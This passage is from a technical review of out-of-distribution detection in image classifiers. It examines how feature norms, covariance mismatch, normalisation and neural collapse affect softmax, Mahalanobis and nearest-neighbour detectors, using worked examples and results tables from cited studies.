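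The other exception arose from random noise, without a deliberate search. When a network estimated age from photographs of faces, its predictions moved towards the constant if the faces were blurred, but away from it if random pixels were replaced with noise. As the noise increased, the network's features grew larger and its predicted ages rose. It may have learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. The size of the signal thus depends on whether an input contains the patterns that the network responds to, and corruption can add or remove those patterns.

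### Filtering for the training classes

Pearce and colleagues reached a similar explanation by asking why softmax confidence detects OOD images at all. Its AUROC ranges from 0.75 to 0.99 across common image tasks and architectures, and methods designed to capture uncertainty typically add only 0.01 to 0.05. Pearce and colleagues argue that a deep classifier filters for whatever distinguishes its training classes. A convolutional filter responds most strongly when a patch of its input matches its weights. An unfamiliar image contains fewer of the patterns that the filters match, or combines them in ways that no training class does.

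Both effects appear when the logit is written, without its offset, as

wₖ·φ = ‖wₖ‖ ‖φ‖ cos θₖ,

where θₖ is the angle between the features and the weight vector of class k. Halving the feature norm has the same effect on softmax as doubling the temperature T. An unusual combination of patterns lowers the largest cosine, c. For K classes with evenly spread weight vectors of length 1, Pearce and colleagues approximate the confidence as

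1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−‖φ‖(c + 1/(K − 1)))).

With ten classes this gives:

| Feature norm | Confidence at c = 1 | Confidence at c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.27 |

The formula assumes that the features make the same angle with every other class's weight vector, and that this angle does not depend on c. These assumptions hold exactly only at c = 1, so the values in the right-hand column are rough. In ResNet18 networks trained on five datasets, both the feature norm and the largest cosine tended to be lower for OOD images.

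Pearce and colleagues also tested the filter on random images. They trained a network on MNIST digits shrunk to 9 × 9 black-and-white pixels, then fed it more than 100 million random images of the same size. The images with the highest confidence looked noisy but contained recognisable parts of the digits. This supports the idea that confidence follows task-specific patterns, but it does not show that confidence was low on the other random images.

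A network with two inputs has little to filter out, because its features are simple transformations of those inputs. Plots of toy classifiers, in which confidence rises steadily away from the data, can therefore be a poor guide to how an image network treats unfamiliar photographs. Many of the distant points in these plots are also scaled-up training points.

### A diagnosis of the remaining errors

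Softmax confidence still misses many OOD images, and Pearce and colleagues estimated how much of the shortfall from a perfect AUROC each of several causes explains. They trained a ResNet18 on each of five datasets, using the other four as OOD data, and compared three scores:

- Entropy of the softmax output.
- Entropy after multiplying the logits by 0.1. Any improvement over plain entropy measures the harm from saturation, where many confidences round to exactly 1.
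- Density of the features under a mixture of Gaussians. Any further improvement measures the harm from OOD features that lie away from the training data but in regions of high confidence. This part also includes the harm from ambiguous training images, which have low confidence for good reason.

They attributed whatever the density score still missed to feature overlap, meaning OOD inputs whose features lie among those of in-distribution inputs. In percentage points of AUROC, the results were:

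| Training data | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, density | Loss from extrapolation and ambiguity | Loss from overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3 | 99.5 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.7 | 98.5 | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 90.9 | 93.2 | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7 | 89.3 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6 | 82.5 | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Mean | 88.4 | 92.6 | 4.2 | 7.4 |

The paper lists 0.7 for overlap on CIFAR-10, but an AUROC of 89.3 is 10.7 points short of 100, and 10.7 also matches the mean in the paper. Saturation did not lower the AUROC on any of the five datasets.

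On average, overlap accounts for more of the loss than extrapolation does, but extrapolation accounts for more on the two simplest datasets. The overlap figure is probably too high because it also includes all of the density model's errors. For example, Ren and colleagues' relative Mahalanobis score did better than the plain one on the same features, so the plain score did not capture all the information in them. A better density model would shift part of the 7.4 points from overlap to extrapolation.

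Pearce and colleagues repeated the test with an EfficientNet pre-trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on satellite images, cancer images, pets, flowers or bean plants. The density score averaged an AUROC of 100.0 and plain entropy 99.5, so entropy left almost no room for improvement. They credit pre-training, but they also used a different network from the earlier test, and these datasets differ greatly from one another, so the comparison does not show how much pre-training contributed by itself.

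### Features that gather around one point

If the signal from unfamiliar inputs fades and the offsets take over, the features of those inputs should end up close together. Huang, Li and colleagues (2020) had already reported this pattern in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, where the features of OOD inputs "with bounded norms" gather around a single point F*, which they call the feature space singularity.

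Their explanation starts from the beginning of training. In a randomly initialised network, all inputs have similar features, close to F*. Gradient descent then moves the features of an input x at the rate

dφ(x)/dt = −Σₘ Θ(x, xₘ) ∂L/∂φ(xₘ),

where the sum runs over the training inputs xₘ. The matrix Θ(x, xₘ) measures how similarly the features of x and xₘ respond to a change in the weights. If x resembles no training input in this sense, its features barely move. In a small network trained on MNIST, the features of digits moved quickly away from the starting point, while those of clothing moved more slowly and stayed near it.

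This account is compatible with that of Kang and colleagues but not equivalent to it. Features can gather at F* without being especially short, because F* does not have to be the origin. Whether a distance-based score rejects them depends on how far F* lies from the training features.

Huang and colleagues estimate F* as the average features of uniform random noise, and treat inputs whose features lie close to it as OOD. On a CIFAR-10 network with house numbers as OOD data, this method reached an AUROC of 0.995, compared with 0.899 for softmax confidence. However, the score combined distances from all layers, and they tuned it on 1,000 images from each dataset, so the result is weak evidence about how tightly OOD features gather in the last layer alone.

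### When OOD features are longer

Müller and Hein say that the claim that OOD inputs have smaller feature norms does "not hold generally", and that earlier support for it came mostly from simple networks trained for unusually long. In pretrained ImageNet models, OOD inputs can have larger feature norms than in-distribution ones. Many OOD photographs do have small norms in SwinV2-B, a vision transformer they use as an example. But in-distribution norms also vary widely in that model, both between and within classes, so a small norm alone doesn't show that an input is unfamiliar.

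Part of the disagreement may arise because Müller and Hein measure the length of φ, while Kang and colleagues mainly measure the length of Wφ, after the next weight matrix has acted. An OOD input can have a longer φ than a training input but a shorter Wφ. Suppose W passes on only the first feature. A training vector (10, 0) then has length 10 before and after W is applied, while an OOD vector (3, 12) has length 12.4 before and 3 after. The OOD vector has less effect on the logits because its large second component lies in the null space of W.

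Feature size also depends on the layer. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Yu, Shin and colleagues, 2022) reports that in a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, OOD images produced large norms in the last block but small ones in the block before it. This seems to contradict Pearce and colleagues, who found smaller final features in the same kind of network.

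The two studies summarise the last block's output differently, which could explain the conflict. The block outputs a 4 × 4 map for each feature. Yu and colleagues take the norm of each map, whereas a ResNet averages each map to obtain φ. A map with a single value of 8 and fifteen zeros has a norm of 8 and an average of 0.5. A map filled with 1.5s has a smaller norm (6) but a larger average (1.5). An OOD image that activates features strongly in only a few small patches could therefore have large map norms but a small φ.

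Yu and colleagues used their observation to build a detector. They cut training images into nine tiles, shuffled the tiles, and selected the block whose norms fell most on the shuffled images. Across six OOD datasets, the norm from that block gave the ResNet18 an average FPR95 of 25.7%, compared with 50.6% for softmax confidence. But it did slightly worse than softmax confidence on photographs of places, and it was not competitive on an ImageNet ResNet50.

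More recent work trains networks to produce smaller features for unfamiliar images instead of relying on this to happen by itself. *BootOOD* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) blends the features of training images from different classes and teaches the network to place these blends closer to the centre of feature space. Blending itself already brings features closer to the centre. If ten class means are evenly spread at equal distances from their common centre, the midpoint between any two is two thirds as far from that centre as the means are. An image with patterns from two classes could have a smaller feature norm for this reason alone.

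### Small signals and large scaling factors

Shrinking features and growing confidence can occur in the same network. Take the networks that Kang and colleagues analyse and add an offset b to the last layer only. Without offsets in the earlier layers, scaling the input by a positive factor α scales their output by α, so

f(αx) = αg(x) + b,

where g(x) is the part of the logits that depends on the input. When αg(x) is small compared with b, the prediction is close to the constant that b produces. When α is large enough, differences within g(x) determine the prediction and the confidence tends to 1.

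With two equally common classes, b can be zero. Suppose that a training image has a margin of 10 and an unfamiliar one has a margin of 0.5:

| α | Confidence, training image | Confidence, unfamiliar image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99995 | 0.62 |
| 10 | Almost 1 | 0.993 |
| 20 | Almost 1 | 0.99995 |

Filtering makes the unfamiliar image's margin grow twenty times more slowly, so the image needs twenty times as much scaling to reach the same confidence. Filtering removes the limit only if the margin is exactly zero.

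Hein and colleagues' theorem covers the lower rows of such a table, where "far" means large in magnitude. Kang and colleagues study the first row using altered versions of known classes, and Pearce and colleagues study it using images from other datasets. Huang and colleagues also stay near the first row because they consider only bounded norms. They locate F* using uniform noise, the same kind of input that Hein and colleagues scale up. Scaling the noise far enough moves its features away from F*, and Huang and colleagues' score would then classify it as in-distribution.

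## Inputs with small features that distance scores accept

When an unfamiliar image produces small features, the network is usually less confident about it, which helps a softmax detector reject it. A distance-based detector may accept the same image. Müller and Hein found that Mahalanobis detectors built on many ImageNet networks tend to accept inputs whose features lie near the origin, including plain black images. They attribute this to feature norms, which vary far more within and between classes than the Mahalanobis score assumes, so they divide every feature vector by its norm.

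### One covariance for long and short features

The Mahalanobis score uses the average of the classes' covariance matrices for every class. If some classes have long, widely spread features and others have short, tightly packed ones, this average is too narrow for the first group and too wide for the second.

In this example, two equally common classes have Gaussian features. The long class has its mean at (20, 0) and a variance of 7 along each axis. The short class has its mean at (0, 4) and a variance of 1. The shared variance is 4, so the score is a quarter of the squared distance to the nearest mean. A threshold of 8.1 accepts 95% of the training data, but it rejects 10% of the long class and practically none of the short class.

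Suppose an OOD image has features (0.8, 0.8). Its squared distance from the short class's mean is 0.8² + 3.2² = 10.9, which gives a score of 2.7, so the detector accepts the image. Only 0.4% of the short class lies that far from its own mean. With the short class's own variance of 1, the score would be 10.9 against a 95% threshold of 6.0, and the detector would reject the image. The relative Mahalanobis score of Ren and colleagues also accepts the image, with a score of −0.2 against a threshold of about 3.7.

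Normalising changes the result. The detector divides each training vector by its norm, recomputes the class means and the covariance, and treats each new input in the same way. In the example, the means move to about (0.99, 0) and (0, 0.97), and the shared variances become 0.031 along the first axis and 0.010 along the second. Every point on the diagonal turns into (0.71, 0.71):

| Features | Score | Score after normalising |
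|---|---|---|
| (8, 8) | 20 | 23 |
| (4, 4) | 4 | 23 |
| (0.8, 0.8) | 2.7 | 23 |
| (0, 0) | 4 | undefined |
| 95% threshold | 8.1 | 7.6 |

Without normalisation, the detector accepts the input if its features are halved from (8, 8) to (4, 4). Normalisation makes the detector reject every point on the diagonal except the origin, which has no direction. It also makes the errors on training data more even, at about 4% of the long class and 6% of the short one.

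A separate covariance for each class would solve this example too, but it is hard to estimate for large networks. ImageNet has about 1,300 training photographs per class, not many more than the 1,024 features of SwinV2-B, the vision transformer that Müller and Hein examined most closely. They note that attempts to fit fuller Gaussian mixtures to already trained ImageNet networks have so far failed.

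### Norms in a trained network

SwinV2-B labels 87.1% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but its Mahalanobis score has an FPR95 of 58.2% on NINCO, a collection of photographs from classes outside ImageNet. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein introduced NINCO in *In or Out?* (2023) and removed images that did show ImageNet classes. A standard vision transformer, ViT-B/16, is less accurate, at 84.5%, but has a much better FPR95 of 31.3%.

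If the features of a class were Gaussian, their norms would barely vary. A squared norm is a sum over all the features, and in a sum of many terms the random fluctuations largely cancel. Let λᵢ be the eigenvalues of the covariance and μᵢ the components of the mean along the corresponding eigenvectors. The squared norm then has

average Σ(λᵢ + μᵢ²) and variance Σ(2λᵢ² + 4μᵢ²λᵢ).

With 1,024 independent features of mean 0 and variance 1, 95% of the norms lie within 1.4 of 32.

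Müller and Hein drew samples from the Gaussians that the Mahalanobis score fits to SwinV2-B features. The norms of these samples fell in narrow bands, as the formula predicts. The norms of the real training features have heavy tails, and their averages differ much more between classes than those of the samples. Heavy tails also appear along single directions in feature space after subtracting the class means. Normalising the features brings the distributions along these directions closer to a Gaussian.

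They also measured how much the covariance of each class differs from the shared one. Their measure is the squared relative difference in variance, averaged over directions and classes, so it is 0 when all classes have the same covariance. For SwinV2-B it is 0.26, so the variance of a class typically differs from the shared variance by about half. Normalising lowers the measure to 0.12 for SwinV2-B, and from 0.56 to 0.39 in the two-class example.

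These differences affect which ordinary images the detector rejects. At the 95% threshold, the rejected ImageNet test images come from 634 of the 1,000 classes, and after normalising they come from 728. The test set has 50 images per class, so rejecting 5% at random would reject images from about 920 classes. Normalising therefore spreads the errors more evenly, but images from some classes are still rejected disproportionately often.

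On both ImageNet and NINCO test images, the score and the norm rise together. To isolate the effect of the norm, Müller and Hein multiplied the features of every NINCO image by the same factor and left the ImageNet features unchanged. Doubling the NINCO features reduced the FPR95 to zero. Halving them made the detector accept every NINCO image, as did all smaller factors, including 0, which gives all NINCO images the same features.

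Since the directions do not change, this experiment shows that length alone can decide whether the detector accepts an image. It is weaker evidence that uneven norms are the cause. With 1,024 features, the average score of a training image is 1,024. Much of that score comes from random variation around the class mean, and halving a feature vector divides what its random part contributes by four. If the class means are close enough to the origin, halved features could therefore be accepted even in a network where all classes have equal norms and the same covariance. Müller and Hein report the experiment only for SwinV2-B, so there is no comparison with a network whose norms vary little.

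### Black images and other simple tests

*In or Out?* also includes 17 tests made of simple synthetic images, such as black images, single-colour images and noise. Each test has 400 images with the sizes and file formats of randomly chosen ImageNet photographs. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than about 10% of the images. Some detectors mostly pass the single-colour test but fail completely on black images, so the two tests are not redundant. Black images can also occur in practice, for example when a camera lens is covered.

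Müller and Hein suggest that the Mahalanobis score fails here because an image with little variation activates few units in the network, so its features tend to have a small norm. They found small feature norms for the synthetic images in most networks. Natural OOD photographs often have large feature norms, so small norms explain the errors on synthetic images better than those on photographs, although SwinV2-B is a partial exception.

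The number of failed tests, out of 17, was:

| Network | Mahalanobis | After normalising |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2-B, extra pre-training | 5 | 0 |
| SwinV2-B, extra pre-training | 10 | 0 |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP pre-training | 14 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet only | 16 | 15 |
| DeiT3-B/16, ImageNet only | 14 | 15 |

Normalising removes every failure for the first three networks, which Müller and Hein present in their main text. Across the 39 networks in their appendix, it reduces the number of failed tests from 354 to 129, out of 663. Twenty networks still fail at least one test after normalising, and three fail one more test than before.

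Sixteen of those twenty networks were trained on ImageNet alone. The versions of ConvNeXt-B, ConvNeXtV2-B and SwinV2-B pre-trained on a larger collection fail no tests after normalising, while the ImageNet-only versions fail 15, 6 and 6 respectively. Normalising gives every feature vector the same length, so short features cannot explain these remaining failures. The synthetic images must have features that point in directions the detector scores as normal.

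### Networks whose norms already behave

If uneven norms cause the failure, normalising should not help a network whose norms are already even. The ViT-B/16 with the FPR95 of 31.3% is such a network. Its features are also close to Gaussian, and its Mahalanobis score does not rise with the norm. Its training recipe, augreg, is a carefully tuned combination of image alterations and regularisation. Müller and Hein also tested augreg2, a network with the same architecture and pre-training but a different learning rate and different image alterations during fine-tuning. Its norms vary widely.

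| Network | Covariance mismatch | After normalising | FPR95 on NINCO | After normalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, augreg | 0.05 | 0.05 | 31.3% | 35.7% |
| ViT-B/16, augreg2 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 69.8% | 45.9% |
| SwinV2-B | 0.26 | 0.12 | 58.2% | 31.3% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 30.3% | 22.4% |

The comparison between the first two rows is strong evidence for the explanation, because the networks differ in little else. Normalising makes the augreg network slightly worse, so the length of its features probably carries some useful information. Normalising greatly improves augreg2, which is also the slightly more accurate classifier.

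The last row fits less well. ConvNeXtV2-B has almost as large a covariance mismatch as SwinV2-B, but about half the FPR95. A poor fit to the shared covariance therefore doesn't predict how badly a network will do, because performance also depends on where the OOD features fall.

Nearest-neighbour distance has the same problem, even though it uses no covariance. Sun and colleagues tested it on an ImageNet ResNet-50 and found an average FPR95 over four OOD datasets of 38.5% with normalised features and about 99% without normalisation. They observed that in-distribution features were longer than OOD ones, which made the distances between in-distribution features large.

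Short features can then have closer neighbours than long ones. The origin is 8 away from a training vector of norm 8, while two training vectors of norm 20 whose directions differ by 30° are 10.4 apart. If the training set contains enough short vectors, an input near the origin will score as more typical than an ordinary input with long features. The ResNet-50 is probably an extreme case, because its contrastive training loss depends only on the directions of vectors and so barely constrains their length.

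In *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024) also worked without a shared covariance. A normalizing flow is an invertible network that learns to map data to a simple distribution, which lets it compute the density at any point. They trained flows on the features of three classifiers, without using class labels, and flagged inputs with low density. Normalising the features improved the AUROC in eight of ten tests. With CIFAR-10 as training data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, it rose from 0.58 to 0.86. It fell slightly in the other two tests, which both used the same transformer on photographs of scenes.

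Cook and colleagues emphasise the opposite error, where a density model can flag a perfect picture of a cat as OOD because its features are unusually long. This matches the two-class example, where all the rejected training inputs come from the class with long features. Both errors arise because the score mixes the length of a feature vector with the information its direction gives about the image.

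### A better fit can detect worse

Müller and Hein say that normalising works because it brings the features closer to the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis score. An experiment by Li and colleagues on the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50 casts doubt on this explanation. They started from the same Gaussian model and gradually moved its shared covariance towards the identity matrix, which ignores how the features vary. The model fitted the in-distribution data less and less well, but its OOD detection improved at every step.

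Their explanation is that a density model and an OOD detector have different tasks. Suppose that in-distribution data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD data follow one with mean 2 and variance 1. The best density model has its centre at 0, so it also gives low density to in-distribution points far to the left. A model with its centre far to the left fits the in-distribution data very badly, but it ranks points by how far right they are, which is the best possible ranking for this pair of distributions. But choosing this model requires knowing where the OOD data lie.

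Cook and colleagues found a similar conflict with their flows. As training continued, the density rose at both in-distribution and OOD features. On CIFAR-10, with house numbers as OOD data, the AUROC fell from 0.96 after one pass through the training data to 0.84 after a thousand. Overfitting explains part of the decline, but detection peaked long before the fit to held-out data began to worsen. They therefore trained every flow for just one pass.

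These results do not refute the small-norm explanation. In the two-class example, the shared covariance is already a multiple of the identity, so replacing it with the identity multiplies every score by 4 and changes no decision, and the features (0.8, 0.8) would still pass. Moving the covariance towards the identity mainly reduces the weight of directions in which the training features vary little, which is a separate problem from short features. The results do undermine the inference that a better Gaussian fit means better detection. The evidence that feature length distorts the score is stronger, because it includes an experiment that changed only the length and a pair of networks that differ only in their fine-tuning.

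### What normalising gives up

Distance is useful for scaled inputs because it grows with the scale, and normalising the features removes that growth. Once α is large enough that αx stays in one linear region, its features are αUx + c. If Ux is not zero, the normalised features tend to Ux/‖Ux‖ as α grows, so their distance to each normalised class mean approaches a fixed value.

In the two-feature network with training discs around (3, 1) and (1, 3), every point on the ray α(2, 1) has the same normalised features, (0.89, 0.45). These are 0.14 from the normalised centre of the nearest disc. The training features in that disc have directions from 0° to 37°, and the ray lies at 27°, so a detector that uses normalised features accepts the input at every α. Softmax confidence saturates as α grows, so neither score flags inputs far along the ray.

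The detector may still reject a scaled input if its features point in an unusual direction. This depends on the network and the input, and scaling the input further does not guarantee rejection. For normalised features, the Mahalanobis score cannot exceed 4/λ, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of their shared covariance, because no unit vector is at a distance of more than 2 from a class mean.

The harm from discarding the norm depends on the application. In a network without offsets, scaling an input leaves its normalised features unchanged. This is reasonable for a brightened image of a handwritten 7 but harmful for a table of weights recorded in the wrong unit. A detector could check the norm separately and reject unusually small or large values. This check would be less sensitive if the norms were heavy-tailed, because the accepted range would have to be wide.

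Another option is to normalise only partly. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, replace each feature vector φ with

φ / ‖φ‖^β.

The direction stays the same and the norm becomes ‖φ‖^(1−β), so β = 0 leaves the features unchanged and β = 1 normalises them fully. For any β below 1, the features of a scaled input still grow without limit, and the Mahalanobis score grows like α^(2−2β), which is proportional to α when β = ½. In the two-class example, β = ½ gives (0.8, 0.8) a score of about 10 against a threshold of about 6.5, so the detector rejects these short features.

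The best exponent varies widely between networks and between OOD datasets, and is sometimes negative, which makes long features even longer. Janiak and colleagues choose an exponent without using any OOD images. For each candidate between −2 and 2, they measure how many directions neighbouring in-distribution features spread out in, and how quickly the variance of these features within classes falls from the widest direction to the narrowest. They then pick the exponent at which the product of these two numbers has its clearest peak or trough.

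Across twelve ImageNet transformers and five OOD datasets, the average FPR95 was 37.2% without normalising, 36.0% with full normalising and 35.3% with the chosen exponents. The choice mattered more for two vision transformers pre-trained on a larger version of ImageNet. Full normalising raised their FPR95 from 35.7% to 38.7% and from 25.3% to 28.2%, while the chosen exponents kept it at 35.8% and 25.3%.

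Janiak and colleagues selected exponents for these photographs, not for scaled inputs, and their search includes values above 1. With an exponent above 1, the longer the original features are, the shorter they are after the transformation, so a scaled input's transformed features move towards the origin as α grows. In the limit, the detector accepts the input if the origin scores below the threshold.

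## Inputs whose features coincide with those of a training class

Rescaling the features cannot help a detector distinguish an OOD input x from an in-distribution input x′ when φ(x) = φ(x′), because every function of φ takes the same value on both inputs. That includes the logits, the energy, the Mahalanobis distance, the nearest-neighbour distance and any combination of them, so a detector that uses only φ must accept both or reject both.

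A single coincidence does little harm if the shared features are rare among in-distribution inputs, because a detector can reject inputs with those features while rejecting few in-distribution inputs. OOD inputs do more harm when their features are typical of a training class. Suppose a share q of OOD inputs have features with the same distribution as in-distribution features. Any score computed from φ ranks these inputs no better than chance, so the AUROC is at most 1 − q/2. A threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs also accepts 95% of these inputs, so FPR95 is at least 0.95q. With q = 0.2, the AUROC is at most 0.90 and FPR95 is at least 19%.

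The limit applies only to scores computed from φ. An earlier layer, or the image itself, may still distinguish the inputs.

### What training discards

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, use a linear model to explain why training produces such coincidences. In a simple version, each input is x = (y, s), where y is the label, +1 or −1, and s is a random number with mean zero that is unrelated to the label. The features are Ax and the logit is w·Ax, which equals c₁y + c₂s for some c₁ and c₂. The loss on one input is then

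log(1 + exp(−c₁ − c₂ys)).

This function is convex, so random variation in c₂ys can only raise the average loss, and the best choice is c₂ = 0. The network can achieve this by leaving s out of the features or by keeping s in a direction orthogonal to w. Cross-entropy is the same either way, but a penalty on large weights favours leaving s out, because the entries of A that carry s add to the penalty. If s is left out, the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1,000) have identical features.

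Deep networks do not reach this optimum exactly. Zöngür and colleagues, for example, could still detect many far-OOD images from the part of the features that the classifier hardly uses.

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Dogs share most of what distinguishes cats from aeroplanes and trucks, and the task does not require the network to represent how cats and dogs differ. Softmax confidence can fail in the same way. A small network trained to tell cars from trucks classified dogs as trucks with about the same confidence as real trucks.

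In a plot of the two main directions of the ResNet-18's feature space, the points for dogs almost entirely covered those for cats. But the network has 512 features, and dogs might differ from cats in a direction that the plot does not show. The low AUROC does not prove that their features coincide either, because a distance can be a poor score even when the features contain the information needed to tell dogs from cats.

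### Missing information and unused information

To separate these two possibilities, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both in-distribution and OOD images and tested it on new images from the same two sources. They call it an oracle because a real detector has no OOD images to learn from. If the oracle confuses the two sets, they conclude that the features do not distinguish them. They count 1 minus the oracle's AUROC as irreducible error.

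This test used two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet. The OOD sets were one of textures, one of plants and animals, and ImageNet-OOD, which contains photographs from classes outside the usual thousand. The oracle still made errors on the harder sets. Larger models reduced the error on ImageNet-OOD only slowly. The largest model tested, a version of DINOv2, which learns from a huge image collection without labels, still had an error of over 5%. An error of 5% would result if 10% of the OOD images had features distributed exactly like those of ordinary images and the oracle separated the rest perfectly.

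"Irreducible" is too strong, however, because the oracle is linear and distance-based scores are not. For example, if in-distribution features fill a disc of radius 1 and OOD features fill a ring around it between radius 2 and 3, every linear score has an AUROC of 0.5. Distance from the centre separates the two sets perfectly. The oracle's error therefore estimates the overlap, but it isn't a proven lower limit on every detector's error.

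The Mahalanobis score did much worse than the oracle. Li and colleagues attribute most of the gap to feature directions in which the OOD images do not differ from the training images. To test this, they computed the main directions of variation in the in-distribution and OOD features together and kept the best 32, 64, 128 or 256 of them, choosing the number for each OOD set by AUROC. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 percentage points on average, and for the vision transformers it closed almost the entire gap to the oracle. The true gain from ignoring irrelevant directions is probably a little smaller, because they used the same AUROC to choose the number of directions and to measure the improvement.

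A calculation shows how much irrelevant directions can matter. Take one class with 512 Gaussian features, and OOD inputs that vary in the same way but have a mean shifted by a squared Mahalanobis distance of 20:

| Score | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance in all 512 directions | 0.67 |
| Mahalanobis distance in 32 directions that contain the shift | 0.92 |
| Mahalanobis distance in 32 directions that do not | 0.50 |
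| Position along the direction of the shift | 0.999 |

The information is the same in every row. What changes is how much the detector's designer knows about where the OOD inputs lie.

Knowing which feature directions best reveal one OOD set does not carry over to another. For one of the vision transformers, the 32 directions that best revealed ImageNet-OOD improved detection of that set but clearly worsened detection of textures and of plants and animals. The relative Mahalanobis score and ViM are designed to select useful directions from in-distribution data alone. They improved detection with the ResNets, but on the transformers they did about as well as the plain Mahalanobis score or worse.

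### Neural collapse

Training can also concentrate the features of ordinary inputs. In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described an extreme form of this, which they called neural collapse. When training continues long after the network classifies every training image correctly, the features of each class move towards their class mean. The class means end up at equal distances from their common centre and at equal angles to one another, and the rows of W line up with the centred means. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two centred means is −1/(C − 1), so the angle is about 96° for ten classes.

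Ten such means span only nine dimensions. In a network with a 512-dimensional feature space, complete collapse leaves the training features with no variance in the other 503.

Whether neural collapse hurts a distance-based detector depends on where the network maps OOD inputs. Detection becomes easier if their features fall anywhere other than at the class means, because even a small distance is then unusual, but it becomes impossible if they also land on the class means. Neural collapse describes only the training inputs, so it does not determine which of these happens. If a class's width shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01 and an OOD input's offset from the class mean shrinks from 0.5 to 0.05, the input's Mahalanobis distance stays at 5.

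Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, tested the effect of deliberately tightening the classes. Centre loss adds a penalty on the distance between each training feature vector and the centre of its class. Ray trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without this penalty and tested both versions on house numbers, 50 unrelated classes from CIFAR-100, and noise:

| OOD images | AUROC with centre loss | AUROC without |
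|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.916 | 0.937 |
| CIFAR-100 classes | 0.896 | 0.908 |
| Noise | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Average | 0.937 | 0.948 |

Ray concludes that centre loss significantly harms detection, but the evidence is weak because the comparison uses single training runs. Ray repeated only the version with centre loss, whose average AUROC ranged from 0.921 to 0.945 over five runs. The single run without centre loss was just above that range. Ray also didn't test the Mahalanobis distance alone, but used a small network to combine it with a cosine similarity and the softmax entropy. That network was trained on 5,000 other house-number images as well as noise.

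Centre loss raised the spacing between classes relative to their width from 2.5 to 7.5, which contradicts Ray's suggestion that tighter clusters leave less room between classes for OOD features. Tighter clusters would hurt OOD detection if training also pulled OOD features into them, but the experiment did not measure this. Ray also suggests that the covariance matrix becomes harder to invert reliably, which is possible but untested.

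### Training data from a single domain

Yang and colleagues argue that collapse is especially harmful when all the training images come from one domain, such as microscope slides or satellite photographs. Every slide in a tissue dataset has the same staining and magnification, so these properties don't help to distinguish tissue types. A classifier can then discard the information that would distinguish a picture of a street from a tissue slide. Data augmentation may add to this effect, for example by randomly changing an image's colours while keeping its label. The classes in CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, by contrast, come from many visual settings, so some of this information also helps with classification.

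They call the main directions of variation in the training features the class subspace, because after collapse these directions mostly separate the classes. There are usually about C − 1 of them. Any feature vector is the sum of a part inside the class subspace and a part perpendicular to it. Their theorem concerns nearest-neighbour distance and bounds how much its distribution can differ between in-distribution and OOD inputs:

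W₁ ≤ L(ε + 4τ²), with L ≤ 1.

W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which the scores of one group would have to move to match the other's. The number ε measures how much the two groups differ inside the class subspace, and τ² limits the average squared length of the perpendicular part. If both are small, the two groups have similar scores. A related bound for softmax confidence and energy also depends on how strongly W responds to the perpendicular part.

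The theorem states the limit τ² only for in-distribution features, but the proof requires it for OOD features too. Yang and colleagues' measurements fit that requirement poorly, because in 38 of 40 dataset splits the perpendicular part was larger for OOD inputs than for in-distribution ones.

Even with the condition on both groups, the bound is wrong as printed. Suppose every in-distribution input has its features exactly at a class mean, and every OOD input has features 0.1 away from a class mean, perpendicular to the class subspace. Then ε = 0 and τ = 0.1, so the bound is at most 0.04. But the nearest-neighbour distances are 0 for the first group and 0.1 for the second, so W₁ is 0.1. The error enters when the proof replaces a term proportional to τ with one proportional to τ². The detector in this example also has a perfect AUROC of 1. Even a corrected bound would not prove that detection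 fails, because a small difference between scores does not prevent detection if the in-distribution scores vary even less.

For the Mahalanobis score, the argument relies on a constant λ that software often adds to the diagonal of the covariance matrix. A perpendicular displacement of length d then adds at most d²/λ to the score. For d = 0.1, this bound is 0.01 if λ is 1 and 10 if λ is 0.001. With a small λ, even a small displacement can therefore raise the score substantially.

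Yang and colleagues tested ResNet-50 networks on eight datasets, withholding about a third of the classes from training. They report false alarms, meaning the share of ordinary images that a detector flags when its threshold catches 95% of the OOD images. They also measured the effective rank of the features, which equals n when n directions share the variance equally. These are their results for the Mahalanobis score:

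| Training images | Classes | Effective rank | False alarms, other domains | False alarms, withheld classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 6 | 5.2 | 12.7% | 40.6% |
| Kidney tissue | 5 | 5.3 | 3.7% | 91.3% |
| Satellite images | 7 | 8.1 | 13.7% | 51.4% |
| Clothing | 7 | 6.2 | 6.3% | 75.5% |
| Food | 67 | 65.3 | 52.2% | 76.8% |
| Yoga poses | 4 | 4.5 | 30.2% | 70.7% |
| Waste | 6 | 79.0 | 14.5% | 57.5% |
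| Rocks | 5 | 307.9 | 46.5% | 83.5% |

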